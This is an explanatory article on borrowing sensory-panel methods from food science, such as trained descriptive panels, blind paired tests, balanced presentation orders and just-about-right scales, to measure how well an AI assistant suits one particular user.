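# Measuring how well an AI assistant suits a particular person: methods from sensory panels

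## What sensory panels measure, and why fit needs two kinds of judge

Sensory evaluation is a branch of food and consumer-goods research that uses people's senses to measure products. Companies use it to learn whether a new recipe tastes different from the old one, how it differs, and whether buyers will like it. A sensory panel is a group of people who taste, smell or handle products under controlled conditions and record their judgments for statistical analysis. Researchers hide the brand, label each sample with a random three-digit code and seat the judges apart, so that neither reputation nor a neighbour's opinion affects the result.

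Someone who wants to know which AI assistant suits them faces a similar problem. In such a test, the assistant takes the place of the food product. An assistant here means one version of one model, with its settings and system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model) held fixed. Fit is how well an assistant suits a particular person for that person's own tasks, so an assistant that fits one person may fit another badly. Food researchers have spent more than eighty years turning private judgments of this sort into repeatable numbers. The case for borrowing their procedure rests largely on reasoning about the method, because the evidence on AI assistants covers only individual steps of it.

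### Describing a product and liking it

The test and the people who take it must match the question, a rule that Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls the field's central dogma. To find out what a product is like, researchers use descriptive analysis, in which a trained panel of typically 8 to 12 people rates products on agreed, defined attributes. An attribute is one describable quality, such as sweetness in a drink, or length, hedging or warmth in an assistant's answers. To find out whether people like the product, researchers recruit 100 or more untrained people who regularly use that kind of product. These users often answer on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely".

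Researchers do not ask panelists which product they like; "That is not their job", Lawless writes. They also do not ask users to analyze a product attribute by attribute, because users have no common vocabulary. Panelists, for instance, often have to learn the word "astringency" from examples.

A constructed example shows why the split matters for AI assistants. Two assistants, P and Q, answer a question about withholding rent. P writes 600 words with five qualifications, and Q writes 80 words with one. Trained panelists can report that P's answer is longer and more hedged, but whether that is good depends on the reader. A housing adviser who needs to know the exceptions gives P an 8 on the nine-point scale and Q a 4. A tenant reading on a phone between shifts gives P a 3 and Q a 7. Both assistants average 5.5, which hides each reader's clear preference. Statisticians use the term interaction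 for the part of a rating that remains after accounting for the user's average and the assistant's average. A measure of fit has to capture this interaction, which here is two points in P's favour for the adviser and two points in Q's favour for the tenant.

Lawless likewise warns that the mean rating of a food can mislead when some consumers strongly like it and others strongly dislike it. The panel's description is still useful then because it explains the split. From the panel's ratings, a researcher can see that the adviser and the tenant differ over length and hedging, and can predict how much each would like a third assistant, R.

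*Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues, 2021) notes that decision makers tend to ask "Which is the best?", a question trained assessors cannot answer. Ares and Varela give two reasons in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*. Training teaches panelists to set their own preferences aside, and a group of about ten could not represent a market anyway. They also cite research on olive oil in which most consumers' liking did not match the experts' quality ratings. Those consumers liked the oil more when it had fusty, musty and rancid notes, which the experts count as defects.

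The other half of the rule is more open to dispute. Ares and Varela argue that untrained people can describe products reliably with a method that suits them, such as sorting samples into groups or ticking words on a list. In one experiment on vanilla milk desserts, the great majority of consumers could not use an intensity scale to show differences in texture, yet their average ratings separated the samples much as a trained panel had. Averaging can therefore give a company a cheap description of its desserts. It helps less with fit, where the aim is to learn about one person and there are no other people's ratings to average. If a single user calls an answer "too long", the remark mixes a description with a complaint, so we can't tell whether the answer was long or the user was impatient.

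Trained panels can also miss how one attribute affects the perception of another. Ares and Varela describe two espressos made from the same coffee but with different foam. Panelists who rate one attribute at a time may find them equally bitter, while consumers, who judge the whole cup, reject one as too bitter. Similarly, a user may overlook three caveats in a long answer but find that they dominate a short one, even if panelists give both answers the same rating for hedging.

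### From expert tasters to trained panels

Before panels, companies relied on a single expert, such as a brewmaster, perfumer or tea taster. Stone and Sidel (2004), in *Sensory Evaluation Practices*, call this person "the N of 1", a sample of one. Experts drew up scorecards, including a 100-point card for butter and a 20-point card for wine, and people came to read the scores as measures of what consumers would accept. Stone and Sidel say this worked tolerably well while the industry mostly preserved single crops for regional markets, but failed as processed foods multiplied and competition became national. They are not neutral, since they made their careers in the methods that replaced the expert, but the olive-oil result supports the same conclusion.

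The US Army, which had learned that soldiers would not always eat a nutritious ration, gave the study of liking much of its early support. David Peryam, a psychologist at the Army's food institute in Chicago, led the work that produced the nine-point scale in the early 1950s. Heymann (2019), in *A personal history of sensory science*, reports that the developers also considered eleven points but rejected the idea because the categories would not fit neatly across a typed page. Even after this work, Stone and Sidel recall, government programmes of the 1960s and early 1970s developed foods for malnourished people who rejected product after product, mainly because nobody had checked whether they found the food acceptable.

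Descriptive testing developed separately, at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little in Massachusetts. Its chemists devised the Flavor Profile, which Berenstein, in *Flavor Consulting at Arthur D. Little, Inc*, dates to 1949. It replaced the single expert with about six trained people who discussed a product and agreed on a joint description. Experimental psychologists objected that one member could sway the group. The rating scale also included a symbol with no numerical value, which ruled out statistical analysis.

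In 1974 Stone, Sidel and their co-workers published Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, which kept the trained group but dropped the joint verdict. Panelists still agree on a vocabulary, but each then rates every product alone, several times, by marking a point on a line. The original method used four to six repeats, and Heymann gives three as today's standard. Researchers could now check whether a panelist gives the same product the same rating twice, and could relate the ratings to data from other groups, including users' ratings of liking. Later descriptive methods vary this design, but most keep the individual ratings and the repeats.

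### How a leaderboard turns votes into a ranking

The best-known public comparisons of AI assistants measure only liking. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. In 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the visitor then voted for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and learned the models' names only afterwards. Food companies run the same kind of blind preference test, but on Arena each voter brings a different task and nobody describes the answers.

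A leaderboard is a single ranking made by pooling many people's votes. Arena's ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each assistant a positive number, its strength s, and predicts the outcome of a comparison from two strengths:

P(a beats b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b)

An assistant with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so the analyst can choose the scale. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With those strengths, each assistant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, refit the model to about 89,000 Arena votes. They count a tie as half a win for each side, leave out the "both bad" votes, and give less weight to each vote on a pair that the site matched often. They then convert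 the strengths to the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula in 1929 for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls that his interest grew out of statistics for sensory tests. In a small example from the 1952 paper that bears on fit, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge tasted every pair of diets five times.

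| Wins | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (out of 10) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge 2 (out of 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Pooled (out of 20) | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The pooled ranking puts diet 2 first and diet 1 last, although the second judge liked diet 1 best. The strengths that Bradley reports imply that diet 2 beats diet 1 in 90 percent of comparisons for the first judge and 36 percent for the second. Pooling gives 63 percent, which is wrong for both. A test on the pooled votes finds no reliable difference between the diets (chi-square 1.07, two degrees of freedom). The test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5, which would happen by chance only once or twice in a hundred trials if the judges shared the same tastes. These probabilities are rough because there were so few tastings, but the diets plainly differed in opposite directions for the two judges, and pooling the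 votes hid this.

Something similar happens on Arena, on a far larger scale. Moondra and colleagues find that most decisive votes are cancelled by an opposing vote on the same pair of models (nearly two-thirds according to their abstract, 72 percent according to their introduction). These opposing votes don't necessarily reflect different tastes, because the voters wrote different prompts. Two cancelling votes may even come from the same person, since the dataset does not identify voters. Bradley and Terry could distinguish differences in taste from a judge's inconsistency because the pork judges had tasted each pair five times. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) provides more direct evidence that Arena users' tastes differ. It computed separate rankings for 115 active users and found that they diverged sharply from the pooled ranking.

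Votes also don't show why an answer won. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, examines how length and formatting affect votes. It notes that earlier work on Arena had adjusted the ranking for such features but could not determine whether they were a bias or a sign of quality. In the rent example, the question has no general answer because the extra length is a benefit to the adviser and a drawback for the tenant. A researcher needs both the description and the individual's liking to see that.

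### A score that is personal and still recurs

Pluralistic alignment is the goal of making AI systems serve people with different values and preferences. Developers pursuing it need to know which differences between people are real and lasting, so that they don't average those differences out or design systems around noise.

A fit score therefore has to be both personal and repeatable. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A leaderboard score is stable because it pools thousands of votes, but pooling hides how individual voters differ. One person's choice between two assistants is personal, but they may choose differently a week later.

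Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, required members of small trained panels to show that they could repeat their judgments. For consumer preference panels, he asked instead for a large, representative sample of the market. That is reasonable when the goal is a market average, because one erratic consumer among hundreds has little effect on the result. Fit concerns one user's liking, so that user must also show that they can repeat their judgments, a check food researchers usually reserve for trained panelists.

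Standards can also shift while the assistants stay the same. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1 percent, and it also rose within the same voters. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy, but on the whole they had not changed which answer they preferred. The models are long out of date, but the finding is about the voters, and it is a reason to base a fit score more on comparisons than on absolute ratings. Individual preferences may still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total, so a test of fit has to check each user separately.

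The full procedure has eight steps, in this order:

1. Set up the test: choose tasks from the person's own life, hide which assistant wrote which answer, and settle the exact question.
2. Describe the assistants on defined attributes with a trained panel.
3. Calibrate the panelists, so that they use the words and the scales alike.
4. Check repeatability by giving the user some of the same comparisons again, without sight of the first answers.
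5. Compare the user's own ranking with the leaderboard.
6. Map users' preferences against the panel's descriptions instead of averaging them.
7. Follow the user's liking over weeks of ordinary use.
8. Report the result, with its uncertainty, in a form that serves people who differ.

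## Setting up the test: tasks, blind presentation and the question asked

Many people who use AI assistants already compare them on their own work, a habit called vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and tried to turn it into a procedure. They surveyed 51 volunteers from X and Reddit, nearly all of them technical people who use AI every day. Of those who answered each question, 82 percent had vibe-tested a model, and 86 percent had encountered one that felt clearly better or worse than its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most common complaint, from 61 percent, was that benchmarks fail to measure fit with a person's own workflow. Because the respondents were enthusiasts, these figures probably overstate how common vibe-testing is among ordinary users.

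The survey also shows weaknesses in the informal test. About 74 percent of respondents try tasks from their own work, but only 39 percent rerun a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Half improvise their prompts each time, and 10 percent keep a consistent set.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Two AI models picked out each passage in which a reviewer tried an assistant on a concrete task, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They chose the reports for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how often they run them. From the reports and the survey they drew up two lists:

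- Input dimensions describe what people test: the type of task, its complexity, its real-world setting, the role or audience the user names, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how tight its constraints are, and whether it supplies material to work from.
- Output dimensions describe how people compare and judge the answers: the way they set up the comparison, correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the user's workflow, friction (resistance to what the user wants), handling of ambiguity, reliability, trustworthiness, and how human the assistant seems.

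The output list mixes descriptive items with items about liking. A trained panelist could rate how many new ideas an answer introduces at once, but only the user can say whether the answer fits their work.

### The person's own tasks or a shared set

A user's own tasks are the most relevant, but nobody else has the same tasks, so it is hard to compare results between users. A shared set of tasks allows that comparison but may contain nothing the user would ever ask an assistant to do.

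Food researchers face a similar choice between tasting at home and in a laboratory. Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, compared the two with 322 people who drank almond beverages and 287 who ate vegan ramen. In the laboratory, staff cooked every bowl of ramen by the manufacturer's recipe, while people at home could cook it as they liked. Location had only a small effect. On the nine-point liking scale, for example, the main almond drink scored 6.5 for flavour at home and 6.1 in the laboratory.

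With an AI assistant the choice of task probably matters much more, because the answer depends so heavily on the prompt. Itzhak and colleagues tested this on short Python programming problems. They wrote four personas, which are descriptions of invented users: a Beginner, an Intermediate learner, an AI Researcher and an Advanced developer. Their pipeline had three steps:

1. An AI model turned a description of the user into a profile of the tasks and answers that user prefers.
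2. An AI model rewrote each benchmark problem as that user might ask it. The Beginner's version, for instance, asked for simple code with explanations.
3. AI judges compared two models' answers from that user's standpoint, seeing each pair in both orders. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges' ratings on the output dimensions decided, weighted by what the persona cared about.

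As a control, the researchers paraphrased the problems without adding anything about the user. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B on 100 problems. Both are OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 is from November 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B is the smaller of the two.

| Persona | Original prompts | Neutral paraphrases | Personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
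| Intermediate | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI Researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

For the Beginner, GPT-5.1 lost almost every comparison on the original prompts but won three-quarters of those on the personalized ones. Correctness explains little of the result on the original prompts, since both models solved about 94 percent of those problems. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor. A beginner who sends only the problem therefore gets a lesson only from GPT-OSS-20B, but can get one from either model by asking for an explanation.

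The personas also disagreed much less on personalized prompts. Their win rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.91 on the original problems and from 0.43 to 0.77 on the personalized versions. So a shared set of prompts without personalization measures how well an assistant's default manner suits a person, and it can exaggerate differences in fit that would shrink once people asked for what they wanted.

It is unclear how far to trust the reversal. Rewriting changed the prompts' length, context, constraints and requested style all at once. When the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple", the Beginner's figure rose only to 0.16. The two competing models were also among the three judges, but the remaining judge alone still gave 0.72. The result depended more on which model rewrote the prompts. When Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, rewrote them, the figure reached only 0.40,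 so GPT-5.1 still lost. Itzhak and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-5.1 was no longer one of the judges, but the outside judge's 0.72 makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

As a human check, six graduate students judged 32 comparisons on behalf of two of the personas. Pairs of students agreed 94 percent of the time on original prompts but only 40 percent on personalized ones, which the researchers call inconclusive. The students did not compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so the jump from 0.03 to 0.77 is based only on AI judgments. It was also measured with invented users on single-turn coding tasks, with no follow-up questions. A profile built from a real beginner's Reddit posts gave a similar rise, from 0.04 to 0.68, but on only 25 problems.

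A fit test can avoid several of these problems by asking the real person. The user supplies prompts exactly as they typed them and judges the answers, so the test doesn't need a model to predict how they write or a student to imagine their tastes. The prompts are best drawn at random from the user's chat history, because people asked to recall their tasks may name the unusual ones.

However, a trained panel can describe the answers to private tasks only if the user is willing to share them, and 49 percent of the survey's respondents refused to let the researchers publish their prompts. A reasonable compromise is to use mostly the person's own tasks and add a small shared set that every user and panelist sees. Researchers can then compare people on the shared set and use each person's own tasks to check whether those comparisons hold for the work they actually do.

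### Fixing the version and sampling its answers

A food company can serve everyone from one batch of a product, but an AI provider can update an assistant's model or system prompt without the user noticing. Itzhak and colleagues therefore advise testers to report the model version, system prompt, settings and number of responses per prompt. For GPT-5.1, they report the dated version, the amount of reasoning allowed and the maximum output length. Someone testing a consumer app can rarely see all this, but can at least collect every answer within a day or two, record the date and visible settings, and switch off the assistant's memory so that earlier chats don't affect its answers.

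An assistant can answer the same prompt differently each time, even if nothing about it has changed, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A single response may therefore be better or worse than the assistant's typical one. Itzhak and colleagues used one response per prompt to save money, after partial runs with several of the models had given consistent win rates. They could average their results across 100 problems, which is more than most users will read.

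A little arithmetic helps a user decide how to spend a limited number of comparisons. Suppose the user compares P and Q on n tasks and sees d pairs of responses for each. If the tasks are a random sample of the person's work, the variance of the user's average preference (how much it would vary from one such test to another) is

V = v_task / n + v_draw / (n × d)

The variance in preference between tasks is v_task, and the variance between pairs of responses to the same task is v_draw. In a hypothetical example, both equal 1 and the user has time for 24 comparisons. If the user sees 24 tasks once each, the estimate of their average preference has a variance of 1/24 + 1/24, or about 0.08. If they see eight tasks three times each, the variance is 1/8 + 1/24, or about 0.17. The user's time is therefore better spent on new tasks than on repeats.

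A user who sees every task only once can't tell whether an assistant lost because it handles that task badly or because it happened to give a poor response. Since generating text takes much less effort than reading it, the tester can collect three responses per prompt from each assistant and show one at random. For a few tasks, the user then judges the other responses as well. Nobody should pick out the best response, because the user won't have that help in daily life. The tester also needs to store the exact texts to check later whether the user judges them the same way again.

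### Hiding the names and balancing the order

Random codes can replace the assistants' names, as they replace brand names in a tasting, but the text of an answer can still reveal which assistant wrote it. The tester should delete any sentence in which an assistant names itself or its maker, but keep headings, bullet points and emoji, because the user will see them in regular use. At the end, the user can guess which assistant was which. If the guesses are mostly right, the codes did not hide the assistants' identities well, and the user's opinion of the companies may have affected the result.

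The order in which people try products also affects their ratings. In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018) gave 540 people three grape juices of clearly different quality, with 90 people assigned to each of the six possible orders. The juice in the last position averaged 5.7 for taste, against 5.9 to 6.0 in the other two positions. Carry-over, the effect of the previous product on the next rating, was smaller. In one analysis it was at most 0.15 of a point and not statistically reliable.

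A good design balances both position and carry-over. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out how many sequences this takes. An even number of products needs as many sequences as there are products, and an odd number needs twice as many. MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989), in *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*, applied these designs to consumer tests. For the three assistants P, Q and R, the rule gives six sequences. In this constructed plan, one user rates all three assistants on six tasks:

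| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |
| 4 | R | Q | P |
| 5 | P | R | Q |
| 6 | Q | P | R |

Each assistant appears twice in every position and directly follows each of the others twice. The tester assigns the rows to tasks at random, and repeats the plan for another six tasks.

In food research this balancing usually works across people. Torrico and colleagues gave each person only one order and let the order effects cancel out in the average of all 540 people. A fit test has only one person, so that person has to see all the orders. When answers are shown side by side, their left and right positions also have to be balanced within that person's comparisons. Suppose a user has no preference but picks the left-hand answer 60 percent of the time. P appears to win 60 percent of comparisons if it is always on the left, but its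 win rate is correctly 50 percent if it is on the left half the time.

The other answers in a session also affect ratings. People tend to like a product less when they try it alongside better ones and more alongside worse ones. *Hedonic scaling* (Lim, 2011) traces this observation to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the same ramen averaged 7.2 when people rated it on its own and 6.4 when they rated it among others. A weak assistant R could likewise raise the ratings of P and Q. A rating of 7 from one session therefore can't be compared with a 7 from a session with a different line-up.

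Long sessions are tiring. Food researchers usually recommend five or six samples in one laboratory session, according to Yoon and colleagues, though one earlier study found no harm with twelve. In their own test, adding more samples affected ratings of the ramen more in the laboratory than at home, where people tried only one sample a day. Reading is tiring too. The students who judged coding answers for Itzhak and colleagues needed about an hour to make 12 comparisons on seven dimensions each, and some said they skimmed the longest answers. At that pace, comparing all three pairs of assistants on six tasks would take an hour and a half. Someone who only has to pick a winner should be faster, but two or three sessions on different days are still safer than one long one. Each session can open with a practice comparison that does not count.

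### Choosing the question

The simplest question is which of two answers the user prefers. ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, a collection of advice from sensory researchers, describes this paired test as quick, easy and sensitive to differences. However, pooling the choices can hide opposite preferences, whether between people, as with the pork judges, or across one person's tasks. For example, a hypothetical user who picks assistant P over assistant Q in half of all comparisons may find them equally good, or may want P for every letter and Q for every spreadsheet formula. The tester can tell these cases apart by recording the type of task. A choice also does not show whether either answer was good enough, since a person can prefer one of two products and find both unacceptable.

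A "no preference" option spares the user from inventing a choice, but people vary in how large a difference must be before they report a preference. In data from Itzhak and colleagues, pairs of judges, both human and AI, gave the same verdict on 57 percent of the individual dimensions for original prompts. Agreement rose to 79 percent when the researchers left out every case in which either judge had declared a tie, so much of the disagreement was over whether there was a winner. The tester should therefore count "no preference" answers separately instead of splitting them between the assistants. The tester can also show the user two identical answers now and then to measure how often they report a preference when there is no difference.

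The nine-point liking scale shows both which answer the user liked more and whether each answer was acceptable. Its developers wanted something less cumbersome than paired comparisons, and Lim reports that it separates products about as well as more elaborate scales. But psychologists found as early as 1955 that the steps between its labels are unequal, and nobody revised the scale. People also avoid the two ends in case something better or worse comes later, so they often use only seven of the nine points. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2015), in *The 9‐point hedonic scale and hedonic ranking in food science*, argue that the usual practice of presenting products one after another is not always the most suitable. For assistants, the obvious alternative is to have the user rate the answers to one prompt side by side.

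Lim also warns that the scale does not support meaningful comparisons of liking between individuals, which limits what the example of the housing adviser and the tenant can show. The two readers ranked the assistants in opposite order, and that would be true whatever the size of the steps on the scale. The two-point interaction is less certain, because it assumes that every step is the same size and means the same to both readers.

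A "just about right" scale, on which the user rates an answer as too short, just right or too long, shows what the user would change, which a choice or a liking score does not. As the standards organization ASTM explains in *Just-About-Right (JAR) Scales* (2009), people rate a product on this scale by comparing it with their own ideal. The rating therefore combines a description with a preference, which makes the scale unsuitable for trained panelists but useful for measuring fit. If the adviser rates an answer too short and the tenant rates the same answer too long, the tester learns which way each would change it.

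The version of a product that people rate "just right" isn't always the one they like most. Popper and Kroll, in *Goldilocks would approve*, describe a study of five lemonades with different amounts of sugar. "Just right" ratings pointed to an ideal of about 9.5 percent sugar, while liking ratings pointed to about 10.5 percent. A separate group of tasters then preferred the sweeter formula. One possible reason is that people think they ought to want less sugar, though a later study of this effect was inconclusive. Other attributes sound good or bad in themselves, so many people will say that an orange juice needs more fresh orange flavour, whatever the recipe. Ratings of whether an assistant is "too flattering" may have a similar problem, since a user could disapprove of praise and still enjoy it.

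"Just about right" questions can also change the liking scores they are meant to explain. In a test of four dairy desserts that Popper and Kroll report, people who answered these questions gave different overall liking scores from people who rated liking alone. Asking people to rate an attribute's strength from low to high had no such effect. ESN advises asking about overall liking before anything specific. That may not be enough when a user judges several answers, because someone who has just called one answer too long may look for length in the next. It is safer to collect all the choices and liking ratings first, then ask the "just about right" questions in a second pass.

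A complaint matters only if it goes with lower liking. Lawless recommends checking this with penalty analysis, which compares the liking scores of people who found an attribute just right with those of people who did not. *Consumer insights into the at‐home liking of commercial beers* reports that, for each of two beers, 62 percent of tasters said it was too bitter, but the penalty was 3.21 points for one and 4.25 for the other.

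The same calculation works for one user across many answers. In a constructed example, the tenant's ratings of Q average 7.5 when the length was just right and 5.0 when the answer was too long, a penalty of 2.5 points. Length may not be the whole cause, because Q may both write longer answers and make more mistakes when the questions are hard. To find out, the tester can have Q answer the same questions again with an instruction to be brief, and ask the tenant to rate both versions without knowing which is which.

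## Describing assistants with a trained panel

Once the tester has collected answers from P, Q and R, a trained panel can describe them. The panelists first need a shared vocabulary, which food researchers call a lexicon. It lists attributes, each with a definition and usually a sample that shows what the word means. *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products* (Suwonsichon, 2019) reviews lexicons for products including kimchi and cat food. Trained panels built all of these lexicons in much the same way.

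### Building the vocabulary

Panelists start by trying a wide range of samples, because they can't name a quality they have never encountered. For a lexicon of brewed coffee, researchers gathered 105 coffees from 14 countries and divided them into four sets. The panel drafted its first terms on 13 fairly similar coffees, added more from 45 commercial coffees and 27 unusual ones, and used the last 20 to check that the list captured small differences. The final lexicon had 110 terms. Suwonsichon regards a general lexicon based on only 5 to 14 samples as a first draft. Even a carefully selected set can miss some qualities. One panel wrote 58 terms for soy sauce after tasting 20 samples that researchers had picked from 116 for their variety, and a later panel still found seven new flavours in the subcategory of seasoning soy sauce.

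The starting set should therefore include answers from other assistants as well as P, Q and R. It should cover many kinds of task and include refusals and some very curt or effusive replies. The tester can easily produce extreme examples by changing a model's system prompt.

Next, each panelist writes down words for what they notice. In *Quantitative Descriptive Analysis of Traditional Herbal and Coffee Liqueurs*, 13 panelists spent about an hour on each sample and came up with 87 terms for the coffee liqueurs alone. Researchers can also start from published terms, as *Rapeseed Protein Isolate as a Sustainable Alternative to Soy Protein* did for chicken pâté. That saves time, but the panel may look only for what earlier researchers noticed.

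The group then shortens the list. Each term must name a single quality, without expressing liking or overlapping another term, and the list must cover every difference between the products. For assistants, the group drops "brilliant" because it is praise and splits "professional" because it mixes formality with competence. It merges "wordy" and "long-winded" into "length", which doesn't imply that a response is too long.

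Definitions and reference samples establish what the remaining words mean. The panel in *Sensory guided selection criteria for breeding consumer-preferred sweetpotatoes in Uganda* drafted its list of attributes after tasting seven contrasting varieties, then used reference products to help remove some attributes and describe the ones it kept. References also show how much of a quality earns a high or low score. In *Mezcal Characterization Through Sensory and Volatile Analyses*, panelists spent ten four-hour sessions on samples that covered the range of each attribute and agreed on a score for every sample.

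A recent study of chocolate chip cookies shows how much work a trained panel involves. *Descriptive Sensory Analysis of Gluten-Containing and Gluten-Free Chocolate Chip Cookies* (Ola, Hogan and Seo, 2025) used seven panelists, each with more than 1,000 hours of experience. The panel took six hours to agree on 33 attributes and practised for another twelve. Over six days, each panelist then rated 24 cookies twice on every attribute, using a scale from 0 to 15, for a total of 1,584 ratings per person. The gluten-free cookies differed from the ordinary ones on 21 of the 33 attributes.

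A panel for assistants could manage with fewer ratings. If panelists rate P, Q and R on twelve tasks with three repeats, each panelist reads 108 answers. Rating each answer on five attributes makes 540 ratings, about a third of the cookie panel's load.

### Turning "helpful" and "annoying" into attributes

"Helpful" fails as an attribute, though it would probably appear on every panelist's first list for an assistant, because it is a word of praise and people mean different things by it. In *Position*, a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

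Repeat tests can't detect when panelists understand the same word differently. In a constructed example, one panelist takes "helpful" to mean informative and gives P a 12 and Q a 5. Another takes it to mean supportive and gives P a 4 and Q an 11. Both give the same scores a week later, so each is perfectly consistent. But P and Q both average 8, so the panel reports no difference between two assistants that differ a great deal.

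Ghafouri and colleagues suggest uncovering such misunderstandings by interviewing raters about how they read the question, or by testing statistically whether the question works the same way in different groups. A panel leader can also ask both panelists to rate the same answers for detail and for warmth. If one panelist's "helpful" scores rise with detail and the other's rise with warmth, they have been rating different things.

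If people want different things from an assistant, developers can personalize it, but if people interpret the question differently, the researcher has to fix the question. A vague question does less harm when a single user compares two assistants, because that user's own idea of helpfulness is part of what makes an assistant suit them. It becomes a problem again when someone compares that user's scores with another person's.

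"Annoying" needs similar treatment. The panel leader can ask each panelist to mark the passage that annoyed them and say what it contains. One panelist may mark an opening compliment, and another may mark the third warning in a row.

In the invented example below, the panel has replaced the two words with five attributes. All the reference responses answer a tenant who writes that the heating has been off for three weeks and that they are exhausted, and who asks whether they can stop paying rent.

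| Attribute | Definition | Low reference | High reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Number of separate facts or considerations about the topic | "It depends on your lease." | "It depends on your lease, local law, whether you gave written notice and how long the landlord has had to respond." |
| Next steps | How precisely the response tells the reader what to do | "Contact your landlord." | "Email your landlord today, describe the fault and ask for a repair date by Friday." |
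| Warmth | How much concern the response expresses for the reader's feelings | "Report the fault in writing." | "Three weeks without heating sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry. Report the fault in writing." |
| Hedging | How far the response qualifies its own claims | "If you stop paying, you risk eviction." | "If you stop paying, you might, in some cases, possibly risk eviction, though this can vary." |
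| Praise | How much the response compliments the reader | "Report the fault in writing." | "What a smart question! You're wise to check first. Report the fault in writing." |

The attributes detail, next steps and warmth came from "helpful", and hedging and praise came from "annoying". None of the definitions implies that an attribute is good or bad. A later stage of the analysis links the panel's scores to users' liking.

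The two references in each pair differ in one attribute and are otherwise as similar as possible, much as a food laboratory adds different amounts of sugar to the same base. The panel might place the low references at 2 and the high ones at 12 on a 15-point scale, which leaves room for more extreme answers. Some attributes can't be fully separated. For example, more detail usually takes more words. A computer can count the words, so panelists don't need to rate length.

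### Panel methods and cheaper alternatives

Quantitative Descriptive Analysis and the Spectrum method, which the cookie researchers used, differ mainly in what gives their scores meaning. In Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, the panelists are ordinary users of the product who have passed a screening test. They come up with the descriptive words without suggestions from the panel leader. Their scores show how products differ within one study, so a 40 for sweetness from one panel need not match a 40 from another. The Spectrum method ties its scale to references of fixed intensity, so in principle a 10 means the same thing in another laboratory or a year later. Its panelists need more screening and practice.

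Providers replace their models every few months, so a fixed scale would be valuable for assistants. Without one, a researcher who tests a new assistant next year would also have to retest P, Q and R. But panelists who choose their own words are more likely to use terms that users understand. A panel can combine the two approaches by building its own vocabulary, then storing reference responses with agreed scores for later panels.

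Cheaper methods drop the training and ask untrained people to describe the products.

| Method | Who describes | Source of the words | Result for each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative Descriptive Analysis | Trained panel | The panel's own agreed list | Intensities that hold within the study |
| Spectrum method | Trained panel | Agreed list with fixed reference intensities | Intensities that carry over to other studies |
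| Free-choice profiling | Untrained people | Each person's own words | Personal ratings that software fits together |
| Check-all-that-apply | Untrained people | The researcher's list | Share of people who ticked each word |
| Projective mapping | Untrained people | None needed | A position on a map of similarities |

In free-choice profiling, one person may rate assistants on "snappy" and another on "gets to the point". Software then shifts, rotates and stretches each person's set of ratings until the assistants line up as well as possible across people. The researcher still has to work out which words mean the same thing.

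Check-all-that-apply is simpler for everyone. In *Exploring The Sensory and Aroma Characteristics of Rakı*, 100 consumers used it to describe the aniseed spirit, alongside a panel of eight people who each had at least 300 hours of training. When 100 people describe assistants P and Q this way, the share who tick "cautious" for each can show that P comes across as more cautious, but a single user who ticks the word for both reveals no difference between them.

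In projective mapping, people place products on a sheet of paper so that similar ones lie close together. *Assessment of global and individual reproducibility of projective mapping with consumers* (Ares and Varela, 2014) reports six studies in which the same people mapped the same products in two separate sessions. Individuals tended to reproduce their own maps poorly. The group's combined maps were much more stable, with an RV coefficient above 0.75 in every study. This coefficient measures how closely two arrangements match, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match, and ignores rotation.

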